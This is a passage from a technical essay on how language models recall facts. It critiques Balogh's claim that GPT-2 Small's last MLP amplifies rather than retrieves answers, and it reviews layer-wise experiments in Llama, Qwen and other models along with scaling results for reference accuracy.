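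Attention heads in GPT-2 Small show how a sum can contain both retrieval and amplification. Head 8 in layer 9, as described earlier, retrieves some capitals from its own weights. Lv and colleagues report that head 0 in layer 10 has no link from countries to capitals in its weights and is active in many tasks, including ones that depend only on the prompt. They call it an amplifier for the earlier head or, more generally, for whatever answer already has high confidence. Direct logit attribution would show both heads supporting "Paris", so identifying the one that retrieves the capital requires examining their weights and their behaviour on other prompts.

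The additive account also suggests another explanation for part of Balogh's result. If the last MLP mainly promotes answers of the requested kind, it should do well when that kind has few members. Promoting units of time after "km per" puts "second" near the top, but promoting capitals after "the capital of France is" raises some two hundred cities together. This doesn't explain why "Paris" came 6,092nd in Balogh's ranking, since promoting capitals would put it in the top few hundred words. For that prompt, the unnamed neurons of GPT-2 Small's last MLP seem not to supply even the cue that the answer is a capital.

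## Which layers supply the answer and which adjust it

The evidence for the three accounts comes from different parts of the network. Each account could be right about the part it covers if models retrieve a fact in some layers and adjust the prediction in others.

### Promotion in the middle, correction at the end

In their three-step model of recall, Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that MLPs before the last layer promote correct attributes, which seems to contradict the claim that MLPs don't retrieve. Balogh proposes that the two are compatible because MLPs at different depths receive different inputs. In the middle layers, the prediction is only partly formed and the right answer is still far from the top, so an MLP contributes mostly by raising it. By the last layer, attention has assembled a strong set of candidates, and the MLP only needs to correct the prediction where it is wrong.

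Balogh applied the tuned lens after every layer of GPT-2 Small on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text and counted how often the lens's top prediction was the actual next token.

| Layers | Top guess right after these layers | Gain | Tokens on which the right word first takes the lead here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | 3.5% | – | 3.5% |
| 0 | 9.0% | +5.5 | 6.2% |
| 1–4 | 12.6% | +3.6 | 5.3% |
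| 5–6 | 19.0% | +6.4 | 7.4% |
| 7–9 | 34.9% | +15.9 | 17.8% |
| 10 | 37.3% | +2.4 | 3.7% |
| 11 | 39.0% | +1.7 | 3.0% |

After the initial jump in layer 0, accuracy rises fastest in layers 7 to 9, by about 5.3 points per layer, and more slowly in the last two layers. This fits with layer 11 receiving a nearly finished prediction. Most of the 4.6 points that the last layer seems to add under the plain logit lens probably come from the residual stream changing into a form that the vocabulary table can decode.

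The evidence that the last layer corrects errors is weaker. The top guess is wrong on 62.7% of tokens after layer 10 and still wrong on 61.0% after layer 11. Many of those words are unpredictable for any model, but the last layer seldom moves the right word to the top. It also displaces some right answers. The right word takes the lead for the first time in layer 11 on 3.0% of tokens, but accuracy rises by only 1.7 points, so the right word must lose the lead on at least 1.3%.

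These figures describe ordinary text, and facts are a small part of it. They also combine the effects of attention and MLPs within each layer, so the fast rise in layers 7 to 9 doesn't show that MLPs did the promoting.

For facts, the best evidence from GPT-2 Small concerns the MLP in layer 10, where the capital's logit first exceeds that of the country's name. Lv and colleagues measured how closely the residual stream points toward each word just before and after this MLP. The cosine similarity to the country fell from 0.213 to 0.160, and the similarity to the capital fell from 0.197 to 0.155. The capital moved ahead because the country's similarity fell more. The country's similarity was still slightly higher, but the capital had the higher logit because logits also depend on the lengths of the vectors. This change is closer to what Balogh calls correction than to promotion, and it happens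 in the second-to-last layer.

That MLP also shows that it is hard to tell which layer supplies an answer by decoding each layer's output. The MLP's output is nearly perpendicular to both words, with similarities of 0.048 and 0.034, so applying the logit lens to that output alone gives both words a probability of about zero. Lv and colleagues warn against using the lens this way.

### Whether the last layer is special

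Balogh also uses neuron activity to argue that the last layer is special. In layer 11, the five Core neurons are active on almost the same tokens. Balogh measures this overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both neurons in a pair are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The most similar Core pair scores 0.998, while two unrelated neurons that are each active 95% of the time would score about 0.90. The highest score in the other eleven layers was 0.384, in layer 10. Balogh calls this pattern "terminal crystallization".

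The comparison has a flaw. Balogh lists two results for layer 11, one for the neurons already known and one labelled "auto", apparently from the same automatic search used on the other layers. That search scored only 0.123 in layer 11, lower than in layers 7 to 10. If it missed the structure in the layer known to have it, its failure elsewhere is weak evidence that those layers lack it.

A month earlier, Balogh had reported a survey of all twelve layers that looked for the opposition between consensus neurons and an exception neuron, and found related structure in six. Layers 0 and 7 had one consensus neuron each, layers 8 and 10 had three each, and layer 11 had seven. Layer 9 had an exception neuron but no clear consensus group. The two surveys measure different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but Balogh's results suggest that the pattern builds up over the second half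 of the network.

Balogh expects the same structure in the last MLP of deeper models because that is their last chance to adjust the prediction, but nobody has published a test of this. Lv and colleagues found a similar effect in larger models, the suppression of right answers, but their finding doesn't show how the neurons are organised. The effect also varies with the prompt. When they put worked examples before the question, GPT-2 Small's drop in the last layer was slight, and the country and its capital became visible one layer earlier.

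### How much processing a name needs

Newer models have many more layers than GPT-2 Small, so the stages should be easier to separate. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) studies what happens at the position of the subject's name in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, it uses 2,000 prompts that the model completes correctly with a single token, such as "German" for "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

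They first looked for the layer after which the name needs no more processing. They copied the vector at the name's position after a given layer into all higher layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". The earliest layer at which this worked averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, although for some facts it was 15 or 20.

They then tested which of the layers up to that point were necessary. They passed Angela Merkel's vector through only a few chosen layers, and gave the layers in between the vector of another person, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers weren't needed. They searched from the input onward, skipping as many layers as possible each time.

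| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path, counting the input vector | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

"Non-contiguous" describes Qwen's paths and the second paths fairly well, but less so Llama's main paths, two thirds of which skip no layers and which skip less than one on average. The redundancy is more surprising. When the search could continue past the usual end point, it found another set of layers that also produced the answer for about four in five facts. Joining the start of one path to the end of another worked for about a third of the prompts.

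This is another reason why finding where a model stores a fact isn't enough to know where to edit it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a step that the computation needs, wherever the fact is stored.

The model doesn't always retrieve a finished answer from the name in a single step, either. When Hochman and colleagues gave the finished vector only to the layers above the end of the path, and Bill Gates's vector to all the layers below, Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.05%. In those cases, later words must also have needed information from the name at earlier layers. In about 15% of all paths, they needed it as early as layer 0, before the model could plausibly have computed the attribute. Attention seems to collect some of the information before the answer is complete, as expected if the answer is a sum of partial cues.

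Hochman and colleagues can't say whether the model uses the second paths when nobody intervenes, or whether they are leftovers from training. Where the paths end depends on the method. When the skipped layers received a frozen copy of the name's vector instead of another person's, Llama's second paths ended at layer 17.73 on average, almost four layers deeper. Because each step in a path is a complete layer, with both attention and an MLP, the experiment can't show which of the two supplied the attribute.

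### When the answer appears at the last word

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, studied the other end of the process, the last position of the prompt. Rana wrote 2,256 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with 62 possible answers (24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports), and gave them to four instruction-tuned models as ordinary questions rather than unfinished sentences.

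For each answer and each layer, Rana averaged the model's internal states over all the training questions to which the model gave that answer. This average is the answer's centroid at that layer. A new question counts as readable at a layer if its state there is closer to the centroid of the answer the model eventually gives than to the centroid of any other answer of the same kind. Rana rescaled the states first, because a few very large dimensions would otherwise dominate the distances.

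| Model | Layer where readability jumps | Readability just before and at the jump | Wrong answers corrected by a late move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 (47%) | 32% → 71% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 (71%) | 28% → 67% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 (62%) | 35% → 83% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 (62%) | 35% → 74% | 83% |

With shuffled answers, readability was 6% to 8%, and a vector built only from the spelling of the question reached 11% to 18%, so most of the signal comes from the model. A country's centroid learned from questions about people also worked for questions about towns and films, and removing the directions for the answer's name hardly changed the result. The jump was 7 to 19 percentage points for sports and 41 to 52 for the other kinds of answer.

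The last column comes from an experiment on questions the model got wrong. Rana changed the state $h$ at a single layer to

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

where $c_{\text{right}}$ is the centroid of the right answer and $c_{\text{given}}$ that of the answer the model gave. Before the jump, this corrected 0% to 1% of wrong answers. At 90% of the way through the network it corrected 83% to 97%, compared with 2% to 4% for a random move of the same size.

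The late figures are the most striking, but they are weaker evidence than the contrast around the jump because the move by then is 42% to 49% as long as the state and close to the output. It may simply write the answer in, as Rana acknowledges. In Llama-3.2-1B, a move of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of wrong answers at layer 10 and at most 2% at earlier layers. Even a move of 44% corrected no more than 4% before the jump, the same as a random move. Rana suggests that the answer reaches the last position only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there, but hasn't tested this.

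Rana's jump and the main paths that Hochman and colleagues found both come from versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the name needs no more processing after about layer 5, and the answer becomes readable at the last word around layer 15. The prompts differ, so the ten-layer gap is only approximate, but the order matches the one Geva, Bastings and colleagues proposed, in which the model first assembles the subject's attributes and later extracts them.

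This supports Balogh's view that the answer is already present before the last layer. It gives less support to the idea that adjustment happens mainly in the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, readability rises from 71% at the jump to a peak of 94%, so for roughly a quarter of the questions the state settles near its final answer only after the jump. States also keep moving closer to their centroids for about ten layers. Rana's method shows where the states are but not what moves them, so it can't separate the effects of attention and MLPs on these later changes.

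### Choosing among candidates

Some of the wrong answers in Rana's study were near misses, in which the model answered the open question wrongly but chose the right answer when given four options. Near misses made up 60% of the wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B but only 6% in the smallest model. In a near miss, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state at the jump. The right answer was therefore a strong candidate halfway through the network, but the remaining layers didn't make it the output.

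Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions*, reached a similar conclusion from questions in three reasoning datasets. They traced influence backward from token to token and decoded what individual tokens held, and they found the same three phases throughout:

1. **Subject augmentation and broadcasting.** The model adds information to the subject and spreads it to other positions.
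2. **Object retrieval and reranking.** Candidate answers appear and the model reorders them.
3. **Conclusion fusion and generation.** The model combines the results and produces the answer.

They attribute errors mainly to the second phase, in which the model has the relevant knowledge but picks the wrong candidate for the context. Adjusting or fine-tuning only the modules responsible for this phase improved accuracy, including on questions from other domains.

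The second phase combines retrieval and selection, so it doesn't fit neatly into a split between middle layers that promote answers and a last layer that corrects them. The phases are also descriptions of the traces. The improvement from fine-tuning shows that changing those modules can change the answer, but the fact-editing experiments showed that a successful change doesn't reveal what the modules did before.

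### Removing spans of MLP layers

None of these studies of newer models compares MLPs directly with attention. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, do so in an experiment they used to design a method for reducing errors in generated text. They set the outputs of all the MLPs in a window of seven layers to zero, moved the window up four layers at a time, and measured the drop in the log probability of the right answer:

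$$\Delta(w) = \log P_{\text{intact}}(a) - \log P_{\text{window } w \text{ removed}}(a)$$

The test used only TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly. The drop was largest for layers 12–18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and layers 20–26 in Mistral-7B, though in Qwen it was spread more evenly over the windows. Rana's jump falls within the 12–18 window in Llama but comes later in Qwen, at layer 20.

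Removing the MLPs lowered the answer's log probability by 9.588, removing the attention layers lowered it by 3.859, and removing both lowered it by 8.437. If these are natural logarithms, removing the MLPs divided the answer's probability by about 14,600 and removing attention divided it by about 47. The drop was near zero for function words such as "the".

This is good evidence that factual answers depend more on the middle MLPs than on the attention layers beside them, but it doesn't show that those MLPs store the facts. Zeroing seven layers is a drastic change, and removing the MLPs and attention layers together did less damage than removing the MLPs alone, so part of the effect probably comes from attention layers receiving unfamiliar input. If a damaged model defaults to common words, its predictions will worsen most for rare words like names and hardly at all for "the", whether or not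 the MLPs stored any facts.

The signal also appears when the models answer wrongly. In those answers, unusually large drops were more common for the made-up parts than for the rest. These MLPs seem to support specific content, including false content.

The search also started at layer 8, because Ryu and colleagues expected lower layers to mainly handle general language processing. Llama has usually done all the processing the name needs by then, so the experiment leaves out the layers where the retrieval account places most of the lookup. If that account is right about the early layers, the damage in layers 12–18 probably happens at later words, where the MLPs process the information attention has moved there.

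### What attention carries

Balogh says that knowledge reaches the last MLP "via attention", while in the retrieval account MLPs supply it. Both can be true of the same fact. In an example from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, MLPs add information about basketball at the name "LeBron James" and attention then moves it to the last word, so someone who looks only at that word sees it arrive through attention.

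The arithmetic shows how much of a head's output can come from MLPs. At layer $\ell$, the residual stream at the subject's position is a sum of its input vector $e$ and everything that earlier attention layers and MLPs have written there:

$$x = e + \sum_{j<\ell} a_j + \sum_{j<\ell} m_j$$

An attention head that gives this position a share $A$ of its attention multiplies $x$ by fixed weights $W_V W_O$. If one holds the attention share and the normalisation fixed, the head's output splits in the same way:

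$$A\,x\,W_V W_O = A\Big(e + \sum_{j<\ell} a_j + \sum_{j<\ell} m_j\Big) W_V W_O$$

An attention head can carry what earlier MLPs wrote about the subject to the end of the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head adds 3 to the logit for "Paris", of which 2 come from earlier MLPs, 0.5 from earlier heads and 0.5 from the vector for "France". Direct logit attribution assigns all 3 to the head. Removing the head would lower the logit by 3, and removing what the MLPs wrote would lower it by 2, so either experiment could make the part removed look like the source of the answer.

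Some disagreement remains about whether MLPs at the last position add support for the answer that no attention head has brought there. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that these MLPs played a prominent part in extracting the answer in XGLM and EuroLLM. To check that they weren't just passing on what attention had extracted, the study also counted how often an MLP extracted the answer when no earlier attention layer had done so. In mT5, which has a separate encoder and decoder, attention did most of the extracting, mainly around layers 19 and 22. Because models divide this work differently, a finding from GPT-2 Small may not hold for others.

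MLPs at the last position play a different role in questions about a particular time. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies how four open models recall facts that change, such as who held an office in a given year. It finds two routes. In one, the year selects the relevant facts at the subject's name, and attention heads then read them out. In the other, information about the year goes directly to the last position, where MLPs turn it into a preference for the answer that fits that time. The two contributions add up, and most questions use both.

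The second route isn't plain amplification, because a year isn't an answer and so has no lead over other answers for the MLPs to enlarge. It may not be full retrieval either, because the subject's name may already have brought several office holders to the last position, leaving the MLPs only to choose between them.

Balogh's account requires attention to do more than move information between tokens. This may be true for capitals in GPT-2 Small, because the layer 9 head that Lv and colleagues examined links some countries to their capitals in its own weights. For the other countries, the head may depend on what layers 0 to 8, including their nine MLPs, have added to the representation of the country's name.

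## What the 160-prompt success rates show

Balogh's main evidence that the last MLP of GPT-2 Small mostly amplifies comes from testing 160 factual cloze prompts in 15 categories, such as physics, food and capitals. The layer's neurons favoured the right answer much more often in some categories than in others. Balogh attributes the difference to how tightly the prompts constrain the answer.

### The test and its scores

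For each prompt, Balogh added up the outputs of the roughly 3,040 neurons without clear roles, one neuron at a time, from largest to smallest. The size of an output was measured by $|n_j|\,\lVert v_j\rVert$, the neuron's activity times the length of its output vector. This order doesn't depend on the answer, so a neuron that promotes "Paris" isn't added earlier when "Paris" is correct. Balogh then ranked all 50,257 tokens by the sum and counted a success if the answer was in the top ten.

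Balogh ran two versions. In the first, every neuron contributed its vector $v_j$ from the weights, regardless of how active it was, and the right answer never reached the top ten. In the second, each neuron contributed $n_j v_j$, its vector scaled by its activity on that prompt, and the right answer reached the top ten on 18 of the 160 prompts (11%).

We can conclude very little from the raw version's success rate of zero. Only the activity $n_j$ depends on the prompt, so the sum of raw vectors over all the neurons is the same for every prompt. That sum gives one fixed ranking of the vocabulary, and its top ten words can't include the answers to many different questions. Even a layer that had stored every fact would therefore fail this version.

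The table therefore shows only the results with actual activity. The intervals are exact binomial 95% intervals, not Balogh's own, and show which true success rates are compatible with each count.

| Category | Prompts | Answers in top ten | 95% interval | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical events | 10 | 4 | 12–74% | 16 |
| Physics | 10 | 4 | 12–74% | 93 |
| Technology | 10 | 3 | 7–65% | 764 |
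| Music | 10 | 1 | 0–45% | 554 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 1 | 0–45% | 594 |
| Chemistry | 10 | 1 | 0–45% | 887 |
| Astronomy | 10 | 1 | 0–45% | 1,074 |
| Animals | 10 | 1 | 0–45% | 1,616 |
| Historical people | 15 | 1 | 0–32% | 1,812 |
| Languages of countries | 10 | 1 | 0–45% | 26,530 |
| Locations | 10 | 0 | 0–31% | 2,316 |
| Biology | 10 | 0 | 0–31% | 3,041 |
| Literature and language | 10 | 0 | 0–31% | 3,240 |
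| Food | 10 | 0 | 0–31% | 8,100 |
| Capitals | 15 | 0 | 0–22% | 14,960 |
| **All** | **160** | **18** | **7–17%** | **1,858** |

Balogh calls the 11% a "success rate for highly constrained completions", but it is the rate for all 160 prompts, including capitals and food. There is no separate figure for the constrained ones. The median rank is 1,858 in the table and 1,905 in the main text, a difference too small to matter. Because 160 is even, one figure may be the average of the two middle ranks and the other the lower of the two, or they may come from different runs.

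More importantly, Balogh doesn't report how many of the 160 prompts GPT-2 Small completes correctly. If the model hasn't learned a fact, its last MLP has no lead to amplify and nothing to retrieve, so a failure on that prompt isn't evidence for either account.

### Three formulas for what the layer adds

Let $s$ be the answer's margin over its strongest rival when the residual stream enters the last MLP, and let $\Delta$ be what the layer adds to that margin. The accounts differ over what determines $\Delta$:

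$$\text{amplification: } \Delta = g\,s \qquad \text{retrieval: } \Delta = r \qquad \text{mixture: } \Delta = g\,s + r$$

The gain $g$ is how strongly the layer enlarges an existing lead, and $r$ is the support the layer adds from its own weights, regardless of the size of that lead. A partial cue, such as a push toward all capitals, is a form of $r$ whose value depends on the rival.

Amplification alone can't change which word is ahead. It turns a margin of $s$ into $(1+g)s$, which has the same sign as $s$ when $g$ is positive, so an answer that trails before the layer trails by more after it. Only $r$ can put that answer ahead, and it must exceed the amplified deficit. If "second" trails "hour" by 1 logit and $g$ is 0.5, then $r$ must be more than 1.5 logits.

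With only two candidate words, the answer's probability is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The table shows the probability after the layer acts, for one made-up setting of each formula.

| Margin before | Probability before | Retrieval ($r=1$) | Amplification ($g=0.5$) | Mixture ($g=0.25$, $r=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.9 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
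| 3.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The retrieval column shows how easily retrieval can be mistaken for amplification. The layer adds exactly 1 logit in every row, but this raises the answer's probability by 23 percentage points when it starts at 0.50 and by only 3 when it starts at 0.02. If a researcher classed prompts of the first kind as "constrained" and prompts of the second kind as "arbitrary", the layer would seem to help constrained prompts about seven times as much, as if it were amplifying an existing lead. At 0.98 the same logit adds only 1 point, so the layer would seem to stop helping once the answer is nearly certain.

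In the third row, where the answer leads by 2 logits, the three formulas agree exactly, so prompts like that can't distinguish between them. The formulas differ most where the answer trails, and there retrieval still raises the answer while amplification pushes it further down.

Measuring $s$ and $\Delta$ on many prompts would help, but it wouldn't be decisive either. Suppose the layer adds 1.5 logits on a prompt where the answer leads by 3, and 0.5 where it leads by 1. A constant gain of 0.5 fits both results, but the layer could also be retrieving the first fact more strongly because it is more common in the training text. That would also explain why earlier layers favour it more. Balogh says the layer "amplifies or suppresses" signals, so $g$ may be positive on one prompt and negative on the next, and some value of $g$ will then fit any result. The account only makes predictions if something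 measured beforehand fixes $g$. Balogh proposes that the effect scales with contextual constraint, which could fix $g$ if there were a measure of constraint.

### Logits, probabilities and ranks

The test avoids the problem with the retrieval column because Balogh ranked words by the layer's contribution alone, not counting any lead they already had. The problem does affect the experiment that zeroed each prompt's top-scoring neurons. On most prompts the answer gained between 0.3 and 24.3 percentage points, but this range doesn't establish that the effect differed between facts. Adding 1 logit to a word can raise its probability by anything from almost nothing to 24.5 points, depending on its starting probability, so all of these gains are compatible with a uniform effect of 1 logit.

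Ranks distort in a different way, because a small gain in probability can change a word's rank while a larger gain leaves another word's rank unchanged. rOpenSci's *Using a GPT2 transformer model to get word predictability* lists the predictions of the smallest GPT-2 for "The apple doesn't fall far from the". "Tree" has a probability of 75.5%, "trees" 2.7% and "apple" 1.4%. Adding 1 to the logit of "tree" would raise its probability to 89% and leave it first. Adding 1 to the logit of "trees" instead would raise its probability to 7% and leave it second. The same addition to "apple" would move it from third to second, although its probability would rise by only about 2 points, the smallest of the three gains.

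This is why researchers who swap activity between prompts tend to prefer measuring the difference between two logits. In an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a rank-based measure jumps around layer 15, where the answer reaches the top ranks, but misses every other change. Around layer 17, the probability jumps even though the logit difference rises only modestly. The guide still describes accuracy as useful for confirming a result, since getting the answer right is what ultimately matters.

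The choice of measure can also change where a fact appears to be located in a model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) revisited the work of Meng and colleagues by patching five MLP layers at a time. The effect was strongly concentrated at the last token of the subject's name when measured by probability, but less so when measured by logit difference. With one way of corrupting the prompt, the study's ratio for this concentration was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With another, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

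Probability is especially poor at showing suppression, because a probability already near zero can't visibly fall. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, therefore reports both logits and probabilities. It notes that logits can reveal components that push an answer below the average, an effect that may disappear after softmax. This makes logits useful for studying layers that often suppress factual answers, as the last MLP of GPT-2 Small seems to.

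Psychologists have the same difficulty with memory. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example in which the effects of experimental conditions on memory strength add up, but seem to depend on each other when plotted as the probability of recall. According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, some order-preserving change of scale will remove such an apparent interaction if the lines in a graph of the two combined effects don't cross, but none will if they do.

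On that rule, the finding that a layer helps tight prompts more than loose ones is fragile, because a change of scale could remove it. The finding that a layer raises leading answers and lowers trailing ones would be robust. Amplification also predicts this second finding, while constant retrieval doesn't.

Balogh's consensus crossover, where the layer changes from helping to harming the right word, looks like a crossing of this kind, but in average probability rather than perplexity. The right word's rank, which Balogh also measured in the March preprint, follows a different pattern from both. On tokens with five or six active consensus neurons, the layer lowers the right word's probability to 0.94 and 0.90 times its value without the layer, respectively, but improves its average rank by 9.9 and 13.4 places. With all seven neurons active, the probability falls to 0.85 times its value without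 the layer, and the average rank worsens by 4.9 places.

### Ten prompts and the meaning of "Base"

Balogh lists individual ranks for ten of the 160 prompts, five successes and five clear failures, and abbreviates each prompt to its last few words.

| Prompt ends in | Answer | "Base" rank | Rank from actual activity | Rank from raw weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 km per | second | 1 | 1 | 244 |
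| created by Linus | Tor | 1 | 1 | 2,551 |
| 100 degrees | C | 3 | 1 | 68 |
| begins with four | notes | 2 | 2 | 3,159 |
| London occurred in | 16 | 4 | 2 | 372 |
| France is | Paris | 5 | 6,092 | 3,429 |
| blue | whale | 1 | 26,557 | 22,915 |
| Russia is | Moscow | 7 | 33,592 | 5,926 |
| language of Germany | German | 4 | 45,848 | 1,402 |
| food from | Japan | 2 | 48,186 | 2,731 |

Balogh never defines "Base". It could be the answer's rank in the intact model's final output, or its rank in the residual stream just before the last MLP acts. The first is more likely, because Balogh's March preprint uses "Base PPL" for the intact model's perplexity, next to a "No-MLP PPL" column, and the "Baseline" perplexity in April is also the intact model's. The statement that GPT-2 Small gives "second" rank 1 and "Paris" rank 5 assumes the first reading.

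The difference matters most for "second", which reaches first place only at layer 11. If "Base" describes the stream before the last MLP, layer 11's attention had already put "second" first, and the MLP could have amplified it. If "Base" describes the final output, "second" may still have ranked below another token when it entered the MLP. In that case, amplification alone could not have put it first, and the MLP must also have added support for it.

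For the failures, both readings lead to much the same place. If the layer enlarged every existing difference by the same factor, its own contribution would rank the words in the order in which they came in, because for any two words $w$ and $u$

$$\Delta_w - \Delta_u = g\,(\ell_w - \ell_u)$$

where $\ell_w$ is the logit of $w$ before the layer and $\Delta_w$ what the layer adds to it. A word that came in fifth would then also be fifth in the layer's contribution. "Paris" probably came in around fifth or higher, since the unnamed neurons gave it little support and many of the named ones push toward common words, but its rank in the contribution is 6,092. "Japan" and "German", second and fourth in the "Base" column, are in the bottom 5% and 9% of the vocabulary. The neurons seem to be pushing these answers down.

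"Whale" is a particularly awkward case for Balogh. It should be a success, because its "Base" rank is 1, the prompt is tightly worded, and "blue whale" is as familiar a phrase as "Linus Torvalds". But the neurons rank it 26,557th, about the middle of the vocabulary, so the model's preference for "whale" must come almost entirely from elsewhere.

This row doesn't quite rule out amplification, because the rank compares "whale" with all 50,256 other tokens, while its margin depends only on the nearest rival. Suppose the neurons add nothing to "whale" and subtract 2 logits from "sky". The lead of "whale" over "sky" grows by 2, but "whale" stays in the middle of the ranking, among thousands of irrelevant words that the neurons also leave alone. Checking whether this happened would require the margin before and after the layer, which Balogh doesn't give for any prompt.

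Some of the successes fit retrieval at least as well as amplification. After "100 degrees", the neurons rank "C" first but the full model ranks it third. The neurons rank "16" second, and the full model ranks it fourth. If earlier layers hadn't already put these words first, the neurons were supporting lower-ranked candidates, as they would if the layer retrieved answers or responded to a cue for units or dates. But the words may also have ranked first on entering the layer, then lost ground to common words that the Core neurons promote.

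Outside the table, Balogh reports that the last MLP slightly reduces the model's confidence in "Lincoln" after "Abraham", even though it is hard to think of a more tightly constrained completion.

The "Base" rank also doesn't separate the two groups well. The successes have ranks 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the failures 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7. A randomly chosen success has a better rank than a randomly chosen failure 72% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no relation. Even this small advantage may be circular. If "Base" is the rank in the final output, it already includes the contribution of the neurons under test, and that contribution will tend to improve the rank on prompts where the neurons succeed. Ten hand-picked rows can't establish a trend in either direction, though the ranks for all 160 prompts might.

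### Differences between categories and the role of constraint

The 15 categories seem to differ. The three best had 11 successes in 30 prompts, compared with 7 in 130 for the other twelve. If every category had the same true success rate of 11%, a chi-squared test gives about a 2% chance of a spread at least this uneven. The test is approximate because the expected number of successes per category is only one or two. The individual rates are much less certain. The interval for physics, 12% to 74%, overlaps with the 0% to 31% for biology, so the table isn't enough to rank the two with any confidence. The intervals also treat the prompts as independent, but prompts in one category probably share much of their wording ("France is", "Russia is"), which would make the real uncertainty larger.

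The ten-place cut-off also affects the order of the categories. Technology has three successes and music has one, but music has the better median rank, 554 compared with 764. The median rank for historical events is 16, so raising the cut-off to 16 would lift that category to at least five successes out of ten.

Balogh explains the differences by saying that the layer "succeeds when the constraint space is small but fails when it is large". But Balogh didn't measure how constrained any prompt is, and seems to have decided which prompts were highly constrained after seeing which ones succeeded. Someone who judged the wording before seeing the results might well have sorted them differently. A sentence about the language of Germany has few natural continuations, yet it is one of the worst failures. A sentence about when something in London occurred could continue with a year, a month, a season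 or "the", yet it succeeds. If constraint instead means how few answers are factually correct, prompts that ask for a capital are as constrained as possible, and none of them succeeded.

Other features of the prompts might also explain the pattern. At least two of the listed failures end in "is", which is often followed by a common word such as "the" or "a", and the layer may respond to "is" in the same way whatever the sentence is about. Four of the five failed answers are names of places or languages, whereas most of the successful ones, with exceptions such as "Tor", are short, common tokens. A layer that tends to promote common tokens would produce some of these successes even if it stored no facts.

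The firmest result is for capitals. None of the 15 reached the top ten and the median rank was 14,960, so the unnamed neurons in this layer don't put the right capital near the top of their own output, at least when the model is prompted in this way. This agrees with Lv and colleagues, who traced part of the link between a country and its capital to an attention head in layer 9. The result doesn't extend to all facts, because typical ranks for history and physics were far better.

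Chance doesn't explain the 18 successes, because a random ranking would put the right answer in the top ten only about once in 5,000 prompts. On those 18 prompts, the active neurons favour the right word. They might be enlarging its lead, retrieving it, or responding to a familiar phrase, and Balogh's ranks are compatible with all three.

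## Success rates across many facts and larger models

Balogh's test covers 160 facts and one layer of a small model. Other researchers have measured success on thousands of facts, in models up to about 13,000 times the size of GPT-2 Small. Their results show how success varies with a fact's frequency, the model's size and the form of the question, and each account of recall should help explain this variation. The results can't show what any single layer did, because the researchers scored the answers of complete models.

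### A curve in model size and topic frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models and model variants for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service, SourceVerify, scored 8,913 references by comparing their title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records. Another language model scored how well each reference fitted its topic. The quality of a reference, from 0 to 1, is the product of the two scores.

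Smith and colleagues then fitted a curve to 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10}P + 0.46\,\log_{10}S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ turns a margin between two words into a probability. The curve explains 60% of the variance across 384 pairs of model and topic ($R^2 = 0.599$). Model size alone explains 42.1%, and topic frequency adds 17.8 percentage points.

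The formula predicts these average qualities:

| Model size | Climate change | School dropout prevention in rural areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

In the formula, climate change adds 2.1 to $z$ compared with rural dropout prevention, whatever the model's size. Large models seem to benefit much more from a topic's popularity than small ones because, as with logits and probabilities, the same step in $z$ changes the success rate more in the middle of the curve. Making a model ten times as large raises $z$ as much as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as many works.

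The reasoning behind the curve treats recall as a signal that has to stand out from noise. A model stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the concepts must share directions, an arrangement known as superposition. If $v_i$ is the vector for concept $i$, reading it out gives

$$r_i = v_i\cdot v_i + \sum_{j\neq i} v_i\cdot v_j$$

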